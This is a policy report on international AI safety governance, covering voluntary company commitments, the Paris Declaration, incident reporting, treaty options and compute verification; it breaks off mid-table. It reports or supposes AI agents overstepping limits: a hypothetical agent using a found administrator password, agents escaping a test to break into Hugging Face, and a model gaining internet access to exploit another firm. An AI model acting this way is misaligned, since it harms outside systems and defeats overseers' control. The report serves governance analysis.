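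## What have governments and companies promised voluntarily?

Outside the UN, companies have made several sets of safety promises to governments since 2023, and outsiders can now check how well the companies kept some of them. The Paris Declaration of 9 November, the most detailed new agreement of 2026, is also voluntary. It repeats some promises from earlier AI summits but omits the firmest one.

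### Bletchley, Seoul and New Delhi

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four large developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute pre-release access to their models, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

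The Seoul summit in May 2024 produced a more detailed set of promises, which sixteen companies agreed to at first and four more joined later. They promised to assess the risks of their frontier models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Each company would also set thresholds for intolerable risk and publish a framework explaining how it would stay below them. The firmest promise, as the UK government reported it, was to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if a company could not keep the risks below its thresholds. But each company set its own thresholds, so it also decided when this promise applied.

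Shared thresholds would have solved this problem. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed in Seoul to develop them, including for models that could help people build biological or chemical weapons. Two and a half years later, the Paris Declaration contained none.

By the New Delhi summit in February 2026, governments were focusing more on spreading AI than on restraining it. Six days before the summit, the Council of the EU circulated a draft of the declaration (*AI Impact Summit Declaration*, 2026), which uses the word "voluntary" ten times. The draft covers skills, energy, science and access to computing, and sets no tests or thresholds for frontier models. On safety, it welcomes "industry-led voluntary measures" and a shared library of tools and benchmarks called the Trusted AI Commons. A small country could use the library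 to test models, but no developer would have to cooperate.

### Did companies keep the Seoul promises?

The companies had promised to publish their frameworks before the Paris summit of February 2025. Days after that deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the original sixteen signatories, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, had fallen short on at least part of the promise.

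The number of signatories with a framework had risen to twelve of the twenty by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). An undated list, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six companies that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework, but that most of the companies without one were not Chinese.

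The record looks better among the leading American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published some form of framework by the end of 2025. But METR found that nine of the twelve published frameworks contained capability thresholds and only eight set conditions for halting development. So fewer than half of the twenty signatories had put in writing when they would stop developing a model, which was their firmest promise at Seoul. These figures describe only what the documents contain, and it is much harder for an outsider to find out whether a company follows its framework.

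Earlier promises that companies made to the White House in 2023 had the same problem. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies on public evidence that they had kept these promises. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, did best, with at least 60 per cent each. The study's main criticism was that nobody had set up a way to monitor the promises or report progress to the public. A low score could therefore mean that a company had broken its promises or that it had kept them without publishing evidence.

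### What the Paris Declaration commits signatories to

French president Emmanuel Macron hosted the Paris meeting on 9 November 2026, and about 50 people took part, in person or by video. France calls the resulting document the Paris Call, and the Dutch government calls it the Paris Declaration. Its three main commitments are to build a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks, to hold everyone in the AI industry responsible according to their role, and to share information about incidents.

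None of this is legally binding. The table below follows the text on Government.nl. In it, a "duty" is a plain promise, a "qualified duty" is a promise with a condition that could excuse a signatory, and an "aspiration" is something signatories only recognise, acknowledge or consider.

| Clause | Who | Strength | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Establish a common framework for evaluation and risk management | All | Duty | No deadline |
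| Strengthen technical cooperation | All | Duty | No measure of success |
| Publish test findings in a standard format and create a public repository | All | Qualified duty | Covers only "non-sensitive" findings |
| Comply with the safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with independent evaluation | All | Qualified duty | Depends on an authority having a standard |
| Use incentives to encourage safe design | All | Aspiration | Incentives "can be used" |
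| Disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks | Developers | Duty | Recipient and level of detail left open |
| Support independent evaluation | Developers | Qualified duty | Only "as appropriate" |
| Install mechanisms to shut models down | Developers | Duty | Covers only operations they control |
| Deal with the removal of safeguards from open models | Developers | Aspiration | They acknowledge the risk |
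| Monitor new capabilities and protect internal researchers | Developers | Aspiration | They recognise the importance |
| Create clear internal governance with independent oversight | Developers | Qualified duty | They commit to "working on" it |
| Clarify liability for large-scale damage, including across borders | Governments | Aspiration | They "recognize the need" |
| Offer confidential channels for whistleblowers | Governments | Duty | No deadline |
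| Share information and build early-warning systems | All | Duty | Form left open |
| Agree on incident categories and share timely reports | All | Aspiration | They recognise the value |

The clause on independent evaluation has the most qualifiers. Developers promise to support such evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that has never let outsiders examine a model during training could argue that the second qualifier allows it to keep refusing.

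The promise to install shutdown mechanisms is firmer. It covers training and internal use, which the Call for Control's request for pre-release tests does not. But a model can't be shut down until someone notices a problem, and the Hugging Face breach lasted five days. The developers recognised the importance of real-time monitoring but did not promise to do it.

Signatories promise "strict compliance" with safety standards throughout a model's life, but this adds little in a country whose authorities have neither set nor recognised a standard. Developers in the EU already have legal duties under the AI Act, so the promise matters most in countries that have yet to legislate.

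Governments made a firm promise that whistleblowers should be able to report systemic risks in confidence and without retaliation. This could be valuable because employees may know about a failed test long before any regulator does. On liability, governments only recognised that the law needs to be clear. The declaration would not help a bank in Barbados recover its money if an American company's AI agent hacked it, an example put to Mottley at Bridgetown.

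The published versions also differ slightly. The French presidency's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification as urgent priorities. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits verification from the list. This matters little in practice, because the French version does not explain how anyone would verify compliance.

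The table's most important omission is the Seoul promise to hold back a model whose risks are too high. A developer could carry out every duty it lists and still release a model that did badly in its tests.

### Who signed and who did not

The list on Government.nl, published the day after the meeting, has nine governments and nine companies.

| Governments | Companies |
|---|---|
| Bahrain | Anthropic |
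| Canada | Black Forest Labs |
| Finland | Cohere |
| France | Domyn |
| Japan | Hugging Face |
| Netherlands | Microsoft |
| Norway | Mistral AI |
| Sierra Leone | OpenAI |
| United Kingdom | Synthesia |

The Canadian version lists six governments, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It lists ten companies, the tenth being Sakana AI of Japan, and also names four civil-society signatories, including Yoshua Bengio's organisation LawZero. The declaration was still open to new signatures, which explains the extra governments on the Dutch list but not why Sakana AI is missing from it.

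*AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign the call. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, did take part in the meeting. Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer is on the lists of signatories. The Paris Call therefore had less support among leading developers than the Seoul commitments, which Google, Meta, xAI and Zhipu AI had all agreed to.

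OpenAI and Anthropic are the most important signatories, because they build some of the world's most capable models. Several of the others do quite different work, such as Synthesia, which makes AI video, and Black Forest Labs, which is best known for image generators. The declaration therefore covers much less of frontier development than one might expect from nine signatories. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacks teeth, according to Stanciuc.

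### How Singapore's incident-reporting pilot would work

The Paris signatories promised to share information but did not decide how. On 28 October, at the leaders' meeting hosted by Norway and Finland, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, had proposed a pilot as a way to start. It would be voluntary and open to interested countries, unlike the narrow understanding on incidents between the United States and China.

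Participants would first have to agree on what counts as an incident. Wong wants to include near misses, in which a serious failure harms nobody but reveals a significant risk. Even well-known incidents can fall outside existing laws. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance research institute GovAI, California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not reach the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. The brief recommends requiring developers to report near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use.

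Developers already disclose some failures. In September, OpenAI introduced a system for tracking and disclosing misaligned behaviour and published six reports, but it runs the system itself. Wong's pilot would add reports from users, including businesses and government departments. EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) describes an exchange between participating countries but doesn't name an office that would collect the reports. Each government would presumably choose one.

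At a closed-door meeting in Singapore in October, countries asked Anthropic and OpenAI for faster reports of cyberattacks that involve AI, according to *Singapore International Cyber Week* (Ng, 2026).

The reports would have to be at least partly confidential. Wong said any exchange should respect legitimate security and commercial sensitivities. But if governments remove too much detail, nobody can learn from the reports. The reports would probably have to include the model's name and version, which would identify the developer.

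Wong's model for this is aviation, where investigators study accidents and near misses so that other airlines can avoid them. Airlines depend on staff to admit mistakes. In *Opening address at the Asia Pacific Summit for Aviation Safety*, Sun said that the industry should support people who report hazards and errors, because their reports reveal risks nobody foresaw. In the United States, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and others since 1976. It removes names before sharing the lessons, and the aviation regulator generally does not use the reports to punish honest mistakes.

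The pilot would copy only the voluntary part of aviation's safety system. Aviation also has mandatory rules, and international law requires countries to investigate serious accidents. *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust* (Lee, 2026) reports that Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, said in September that thousands of standards and regulations keep passengers safe and that AI would eventually need something similar.

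After the October meeting, Finland and Norway announced further talks between experts from interested countries. They gave no timetable and did not say that anyone had accepted the pilot.

### A hypothetical near miss

Suppose a shipping company in Singapore uses an American developer's agent to schedule repairs. The agent cannot open a maintenance database, so it finds an administrator's password in an old file and logs in. An engineer notices an hour later and disconnects the agent before it changes anything. Wong left many details open, but the pilot could work like this:

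1. The company compares the event with the agreed categories. It fits "unauthorised access by an agent" and counts as a near miss.
2. The company sends a report to a national office, perhaps Singapore's AI Safety Institute. The report includes the model's version, the task, the agent's permissions and a log of its actions.
3. The office removes the company's name, the password and details of the network, but keeps the model's version.
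4. The office shares the report with other participating governments. Norway finds that one of its hospitals reported the same behaviour, from the same model, a week earlier.
5. The two governments warn other users to keep passwords out of agents' reach, and their testing institutes add the situation to their tests. They also ask the developer to find out why the agent ignored its permissions.

The pilot would be most useful at the fourth step, because neither the shipping company nor the hospital could have known that the other had the same problem. It would be weakest at the start, when the shipping company could decide to keep quiet, and at the end, when the developer could refuse to investigate. GovAI recommends independent investigations of serious cases, rules on which data developers must keep, and a "safe harbour" that protects companies that report early and candidly. Only the safe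 harbour would fit easily into a voluntary pilot.

Even a successful pilot would not show how often AI agents fail. If Singapore sent 50 reports and Canada sent five, Singaporean companies might simply be better at reporting.

The pilot could build on existing work. Mathias Cormann, the head of the OECD, called coordinated transparency and incident reporting the most critical infrastructure to build for frontier safety, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*. He pointed to reporting under the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct and to a framework that the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments, is developing. Singapore could adopt their categories, which would also save companies from reporting the same event in several formats.

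### What the network of testing institutes can do

Ten nations agreed in Seoul to set up a network of public AI safety institutes, according to DailyAI's *Tech companies across the globe commit to fresh set of voluntary rules* (2024). The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In Paris, the signatories recognised that it could help make test methods and results "more comparable and accessible" to countries in different regions.

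This is useful because two competent institutes can test the same model and reach different conclusions. One might give an agent ten minutes and basic tools, while the other gives it a day and much better tools. If they agree on a method, a third country can compare their results. The network can also help members divide up the work. Kenya, for example, could concentrate on tests in Swahili and not have to repeat Britain's tests for cyberattacks.

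The network has no authority over developers, so it cannot demand access to a model, delay a release or punish a company that hides a result. Its members have only the powers their own governments give them, and after Bletchley even Britain had trouble getting the access companies had promised. The network can help people agree on what makes a good test, but checking whether a country or company is keeping an agreement is a separate technical problem.

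### Are voluntary promises worth having?

The best argument for voluntary promises is speed. Governments usually need years to negotiate a treaty and bring it into force, but Macron got the declaration less than seven weeks after France's Security Council meeting. The promises also involve companies directly, whereas normally only states and some international organisations can join treaties. This matters because developers have much of the knowledge needed to write good tests and incident categories.

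Voluntary promises can also prepare the way for laws. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, as quoted by METR. Companies had promised something similar at Seoul a year earlier, and several developers had already shown they could write one by the time the legislature acted.

The argument against voluntary promises is that they are weakest when companies have the most to lose by keeping them. Publishing a framework is relatively easy, yet eight of the twenty Seoul signatories had not done so properly by December 2025. Holding back a finished model is harder, because the company could lose its lead and a great deal of revenue. A promise is unlikely to make a company do that if there is no penalty for breaking it and no outsider judges compliance, especially if it contains the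 words "as appropriate".

Voluntary arrangements are probably good enough for developing common tests and starting to share incident reports, because participants get something useful in return, but they are a poor way to limit what companies build or release.

Even information sharing is limited when some companies don't sign. In August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had accidentally gained internet access and exploited a weakness in another company's systems, according to Lee. Meta did not sign the Paris Declaration, so it has not promised to share the details of such an incident with the governments that did. Macron's idea of requiring companies to accept the Paris principles in return for market access would give Meta a reason to sign, but signing would then not really be voluntary.

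## What would a binding UN convention contain?

A treaty would oblige the states that joined it to make companies under their laws comply with its terms, which no voluntary promise can do. Singapore and Türkiye raised the idea of an AI treaty at the General Assembly in September 2026, but neither country described its provisions in its speech. The best guides to its contents are therefore the older treaties its drafters might copy and campaigners' proposals.

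### What Singapore and Türkiye asked for

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the Assembly on 26 September that states must consider every option, among them a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards", as Garekar reports in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (2026). The headline is firmer than the speech, in which he presented the convention as one option among several. He had been even more tentative at the Asia Society in New York, where he asked "Do we need a UN convention on AI?", according to IANS's *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks* (2026).

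He told the Assembly that he worried about people losing control of autonomous systems, rogue actors using AI to make biological or other weapons of mass destruction, and widespread political and economic disruption. Because these risks cross borders, he wanted rules that every country would recognise, as they do traffic lights. The rules would include rigorous testing before deployment, clear limits on what autonomous systems can do, and ways to intervene when those systems misbehave.

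Balakrishnan also said the world might need an institution that does for AI some of what the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) do in their fields. The ITU mainly coordinates networks and technical standards, while the IAEA also inspects nuclear sites. He mentioned both as bodies that set common technical standards, so he may not have had inspections in mind.

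"It is too late to call for a halt," he said, citing the rivalry between the superpowers and the money that companies with frontier models stand to make. He compared safeguards to the brakes on a fast car, which let the driver go faster safely. A convention built on this view would probably regulate how companies test and release models, but not the size of training runs.

Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, had been more definite four days earlier. He said a common international legal framework for AI was long overdue and that work on an international AI convention should speed up, according to Haberler's *Cumhurbaşkanı Erdoğan'dan BM Genel Kurulu'nda yapay zeka çağrısı* (2026). It is not clear what work he meant. The UN is not negotiating a treaty on frontier AI, and the Council of Europe, to which Türkiye belongs, finished its own AI convention in 2024.

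Singapore seems to see a convention as a later step. Two days before Balakrishnan's speech, another Singaporean minister, Tan Kiat How, said that countries with different approaches to regulation could still find common ground on evaluation, incident reporting and communication (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*). Prime Minister Wong also plans to start with an incident-reporting pilot.

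Singapore has unusual experience of running treaty talks. Its diplomats presided over the final stage of the law of the sea negotiations, which ended in 1982, and over the talks that produced the High Seas Treaty in 2023. At the Asia Society, Balakrishnan cited the negotiations on the law of the sea and climate treaties as hard but necessary, IANS reports. The two treaties are very different models. The law of the sea convention has 320 articles, which states negotiated as a single package over nine years, while the climate convention is short and leaves most of the difficult numbers for later.

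### How the framework method works

The 1985 ozone convention and the 1992 climate convention both started with principles and institutions, and states later added specific limits in protocols.

1. States agree to negotiate. In December 1990 the General Assembly set up a committee to write a climate convention in time for the Rio summit of June 1992. An AI convention would need a similar mandate.
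2. The committee writes a text. The climate negotiators needed about 15 months. The United States opposed binding targets, so the convention gave rich countries only a loose aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels.
3. Governments adopt the text and sign it. A signature shows that a state intends to join. The state should not undermine the treaty's purpose in the meantime, but it does not yet have to carry out the duties.
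4. Each state ratifies the treaty under its own constitution. In the United States, this normally means winning the votes of two-thirds of the senators present.
5. The treaty enters into force when enough states have ratified it.
6. The parties begin to hold regular meetings, known as the conference of the parties. The conference reviews progress and can start talks on a protocol. The climate parties first met in Berlin in 1995 and immediately agreed to negotiate binding targets.
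7. States negotiate the protocol and ratify it separately. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emission targets for developed countries. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and stayed in the convention.

The method's attraction is also its weakness, because a reluctant state can join the convention, take part in the meetings and then refuse the protocol that would require it to give something up.

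The method can be quick or slow. Formal talks on ozone began in 1982, and the Vienna Convention of 1985 asked states only to cooperate on research, exchange information and take general measures. Two months later, British scientists published their discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol followed in 1987, with a duty to halve consumption of the main ozone-depleting chemicals, and took effect in January 1989. Binding limits on those chemicals therefore took seven years from the start of talks, while limits on greenhouse gases took more than 14, because the Kyoto Protocol did not enter into force until February 2005.

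Frontier AI resembles the ozone problem in one helpful way, because a small number of companies make the product. But chemical companies could develop and sell substitutes. A developer that agreed not to train its next model would have nothing similar to sell, so it might resist more like an oil company would.

### What might go into the text

No government has yet had to decide which duties belong in an AI convention and which belong in a protocol. The last column below is an illustration based on requests from Singapore, the Call for Control and the Bridgetown summit.

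| Part | Ozone | Climate | A possible AI convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Protect people and nature from damage to the ozone layer | Stabilise greenhouse gases at a safe level | Keep frontier AI under human control |
| Duties in the convention | Research, monitoring, exchange of information | National inventories of emissions, plans to reduce them | A national authority, tests before release, reports of serious incidents |
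| Institutions | Conference of the parties, secretariat | The same, with advisory bodies and a financial mechanism | The same, with the Scientific Panel as a possible adviser |
| Left to protocols | Limits on named chemicals | National targets | Capability thresholds, rules for independent evaluation, any limits on training |

Under an AI treaty, the duties in the third row of the table would fall on states. Norway, for example, would have to pass a law requiring tests, and a company that ignored it would break Norwegian law. A state that never passed such a law would breach the treaty.

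Negotiators would also have to decide whether the convention should cover military AI. Leaving it out would make agreement easier, as it did with the two Assembly resolutions of 2024. But a government's defence laboratory could then train a model that a civilian company would not be allowed to train.

The Montreal Protocol's procedure for tightening limits would be particularly useful for AI. If its parties cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough to tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers. The new limits bind every party, including those that voted against them, without further ratification. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment that states ratify. AI negotiators could put compute thresholds and lists of required tests in an annex that can be changed by the same kind of vote. Otherwise, a threshold chosen in 2027 could remain law long after it had stopped picking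 out the most capable models. However, a government suspicious of global oversight is unlikely to let other states change its companies' duties by a vote.

### When would the treaty take effect?

Negotiators choose how many states must ratify, and sometimes which ones.

| Treaty | What it needed | Adopted | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention (ozone) | 20 ratifications | March 1985 | September 1988 |
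| Montreal Protocol | 11 states with at least two-thirds of 1986 consumption | September 1987 | January 1989 |
| Climate convention | 50 ratifications | May 1992 | March 1994 |
| Kyoto Protocol | 55 states, including developed countries with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | December 1997 | February 2005 |
| Paris Agreement | 55 states with at least 55% of world emissions | December 2015 | November 2016 |

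Counting ratifying states works well as an entry-into-force rule for a convention that requires little of its parties. When a treaty imposes real burdens, governments usually want to know that their main competitors will bear them too. A rule based on shares gives them that assurance, but it also lets large states delay the treaty for everyone.

The Kyoto Protocol is the clearest example. The United States accounted for about 36 per cent of the emissions that counted towards entry into force, and Russia for about 17 per cent. After the United States refused to ratify in 2001, the remaining developed countries had only 47 per cent without Russia, which was too little for the protocol to enter into force. Russia ratified in November 2004, after the European Union had backed its bid to join the World Trade Organization.

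### The same rule applied to computing power

If an AI treaty copied the Paris Agreement's rule, with computing power in place of emissions, it would take effect once 55 states with at least 55 per cent of the world's AI computing power had joined. Any state with more than 45 per cent could block the treaty alone by staying out, because the remaining states would have less than 55 per cent between them.

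The Scientific Panel's figures for the largest known AI clusters put the United States at 75 per cent, China at 15 per cent and all other countries at 10 per cent. On these figures, the United States could block the treaty by staying out, because the remaining countries would have only 25 per cent, less than half of what they needed. China could not block it, because the treaty would take effect if the United States and 54 other countries joined.

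Lowering the required share helps less than one might expect.

| Required share of computing power | Who could block the treaty |
|---|---|
| Above 85% | The United States alone, or China alone |
| Above 25%, up to 85% | The United States alone |
| Above 10%, up to 25% | The United States and China together |
| 10% or less | Neither, even together, if every other state joined |

These shares are rough. They match a 2025 dataset from the research group Epoch AI, but its compilers thought it covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI computing power. China may have large uncounted clusters. Still, the United States would lose its power to block a 55 per cent rule only if its share were overstated by 30 percentage points.

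The method of counting each country's AI computing power would matter too. American companies own data centres in other countries, so counting by owner would give the United States a larger share than counting by location. The treaty would also need a reference date. The Montreal Protocol used 1986 and the Kyoto Protocol used 1990, but national shares of AI computing power could change considerably while parliaments debated ratification.

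Naming the states that must join is a riskier alternative. The treaty banning all nuclear tests, which the Assembly adopted in 1996, needs ratification by 44 named states. Thirty years later it is still not in force because several of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

Middle powers could avoid the problem by letting the treaty enter into force after 50 ratifications, with no minimum share of computing power. The treaty could then be in force within a few years, but it would cover at most a tenth of the computing power in the Panel's figures. It would still give them common tests and reports. Its effect on developers elsewhere would depend on other tools, such as trade measures against non-parties.

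### The campaign for red lines

Some campaigners would rather begin with a few prohibitions. On 22 September 2025, at the start of that year's General Assembly, they launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which asks governments to agree internationally on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026. It also asks that the lines be operational and have "robust enforcement mechanisms". The lead organisers were Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, a policy group, and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of CeSIA, the French group that later criticised the Paris Declaration.

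More than 200 prominent people and 50 organisations had signed at the launch, according to an article on the OECD's AI website. The campaign's page now lists over 300 people and 90 organisations. The signatories include Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, who went on to co-chair the Scientific Panel, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who signed as an individual. The organisations listed include the Chinese developer Z.ai but not OpenAI.

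A red line can prohibit a use of AI or a behaviour of the system itself. The campaign's examples of uses include giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons, using it for social scoring and mass surveillance, and deploying weapons that kill without meaningful human control. Its examples of behaviours include the uncontrolled release of agents that can attack critical infrastructure. The organisers do not endorse any particular line and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

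This made the call easier to sign, but it postponed the hardest work. For example, it is unclear whether OpenAI's agents would have crossed the infrastructure line when they broke into Hugging Face. They were certainly capable of attacking other people's systems, but they escaped from a test rather than being released by OpenAI, and a platform for sharing models may not count as critical infrastructure. The prohibition is not yet clear or verifiable if lawyers can still dispute whether it covers the best-known incident of the year.

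The organisers say that red lines are feasible because they are the "lowest common denominator" for states, and because rivals share an interest in avoiding disasters. They point out that the United States and China have already agreed on human control of nuclear launches, and that all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, have rejected AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. The first agreement is a statement by two presidents, and the second is a recommendation that no court can enforce. Both are useful precedents for wording, but neither is a treaty.

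### What came of the deadline

By early December 2026, governments had not reached such an agreement, and no negotiations under way could produce one by the end of the month. Campaigners were still working on basic questions that summer. Before the Global Dialogue met in Geneva, Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026) again called for clear prohibitions, this time on systems and uses that threaten human rights. Participants at another gathering on AI governance debated how to put red lines into practice under human rights law, according to Global Network Initiative's *Report Launch*.

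Talks on autonomous weapons, the example that states have discussed longest at the UN, also went badly. In November, parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on particularly harmful arms, met in Geneva to decide what to do about these weapons. Guterres asked them by video to move towards negotiating a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", as Deen reports in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026). The parties agreed only to extend the talks for two more years, a softened agreement according to Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

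CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia, had weakened the text, which left open whether any future measures would be binding. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) blames Russia for the failure to start formal negotiations. The talks work by consensus, so a single determined opponent can block them.

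This is a warning for the campaign, but autonomous weapons are particularly hard to ban because armies already use them or want to. A ban on AI systems that help terrorists make pathogens should be much easier to agree on, since few governments would admit to wanting such systems.

### A draft that would cap training

Campaigners have also written a full draft treaty. In November 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Scher and colleagues think superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could cause human extinction.

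Their draft would ban any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations. The limit would be 10<sup>23</sup> for post-training, the stages that improve a model after its main training run. Without this stricter limit, a developer could keep improving an existing model through reinforcement learning. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations would be allowed under supervision. Owners would have to keep any cluster equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a facility open to monitoring. Sixteen of these chips would need roughly five years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations at typical efficiency.

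The main cap is 10<sup>24</sup> training operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's Senate Bill 53. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, would have been legal, since its training took about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> by outside estimates, or 20 times the limit. People could keep using existing models that are safe, but nobody could train a new frontier model.

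This is almost the opposite of what Balakrishnan had in mind. The draft depends on the United States and China leading the coalition, and it says that the political will does not exist. It also accepts that better training methods could weaken the limits, because developers would get more capable models from the same number of operations. The draft is still a useful example of how much a treaty has to specify. It is hard to bargain over a phrase like "human direction, oversight and control", but a negotiator can object to a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations and suggest 10<sup>26</sup>.

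### Framework or prohibition?

The two routes compare roughly as follows.

| | Framework convention | Narrow prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | About one to three years of talks for the convention; 7 to 14 years to binding limits in the ozone and climate cases | 14 months for the ban on anti-personnel mines; over ten years without a mandate for autonomous weapons |
| Precision | Low at first; protocols add detail | High if states can measure the line; low if it depends on words like "meaningful" |
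| Likely membership | Nearly every state, because joining costs little | Wide if few governments want the banned thing; otherwise large powers stay out |

The two prohibitions have moved at different speeds mostly because of which states were included in the negotiations. In October 1996 Canada invited governments that wanted a ban on anti-personnel mines to negotiate one, and 122 states signed the resulting treaty in December 1997, without the United States, Russia or China. The reluctant states have been part of the autonomous weapons talks from the beginning, and each of them has a veto.

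Critics can argue that a framework convention would be too slow and too weak. AI is advancing so fast that binding limits agreed on a climate-style timetable would apply to technology that no longer existed. The climate convention also did not stop greenhouse gas emissions from rising, and annual emissions were about 54 per cent higher in 2019 than in 1990. In reply, supporters can say that states could negotiate the first protocol alongside the convention, and start sharing tests and incident reports before either is in force. This is a good answer to the objection about speed but a weaker one to the objection about strength, because negotiating a protocol sooner does not make a reluctant state ratify it.

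The main doubt about red lines is whether the countries that matter would accept them. According to Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025), the United States and China were unlikely to give up their "full-steam-ahead approaches" to enact any. The campaigners' reply about shared interests is convincing for nuclear launches and biological weapons, where a ban would require the two countries to give up little, but not for a cap on training, which would stop their companies from building the products that investors are paying for.

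A prohibition can also lose members when a rival stays outside it. Finland, which co-led the Call for Control, left the mine ban in January 2026 because of the threat from Russia, which had never joined. Governments that gave up a type of AI system while a hostile neighbour kept it could face the same pressure to withdraw.

The most promising text would probably be a framework convention that also prohibits using AI to develop biological weapons and includes duties to test models and report incidents. Thresholds could go in an annex that the parties can adjust. The prohibition would give governments a definite rule to enforce from the first day, but it would not affect the pace of frontier development. To address that, states would still need a protocol that the United States had good reason to ratify.

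## How could an international body check compliance?

States that limit their own AI developers will want evidence that other states are doing the same. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) argues that without it, governments may refuse any limits, because one-sided restraint could put them at a strategic disadvantage. Methods ready today can find large data centres and count many of the chips in them, but most methods that could prove what the chips are computing need years of further work.

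### What the three functions require

The Call for Control asks states to explore an institution that can set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI models cross capability thresholds.

To set standards, states have to agree on methods of measurement before they argue about a particular model. For a compute threshold, they need to decide which operations count, and whether a model that its developer keeps improving is one model or several. For a capability test, they need a common method, which the network of testing institutes could help them write. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) writes in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk. AISI wants to work out better practices with the companies rather than impose requirements, and those practices could later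 inform formal standards. An international body would probably start in much the same way.

According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors have to check both that a state's declared AI work follows the rules and that the state has no large undeclared AI projects. A body that checked only declared work could easily miss violations by governments that hide their projects.

The institution can convene states in time only if it gets test results promptly. The developer will nearly always have them first, so the institution depends on developers having a duty to report them. It also needs the authority to call a meeting without every member's consent, because otherwise the state that hosts the developer could block the meeting.

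### Compute thresholds and capability thresholds

An inspector could estimate training compute in two ways. One is to multiply the number of chips by their speed and running time. The other is to calculate it from the size of the model and the amount of training text. Training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) of text. A model with one trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 1.7 × 10<sup>13</sup>, or about 10<sup>26</sup>, operations. With access to records of both the chips and the model, the inspector could check whether the two estimates agree.

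The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. A Californian bill that the governor vetoed had a threshold of $100 million in training costs as well as one for compute, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on companies' own figures, with no independent technical means of checking them.

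As companies use more compute, a fixed compute threshold covers a growing number of models that are no longer exceptional. It also misses models that are just as dangerous as those it was meant to cover, because better methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Ansari also describes ways around a threshold. A developer could train a large model, never release it, and use it to teach a smaller one that stays under the limit. Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that no existing threshold regime imposes duties based on the compute a model uses while it runs.

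Capability thresholds are closer to what governments worry about. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each use them to trigger stronger security and limits on release, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). Testers might measure how well a model finds weaknesses in software, or how much it helps a novice with a laboratory task. But results depend on the testers' methods, and a model may have abilities that nobody thought to test.

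| | Compute threshold | Capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
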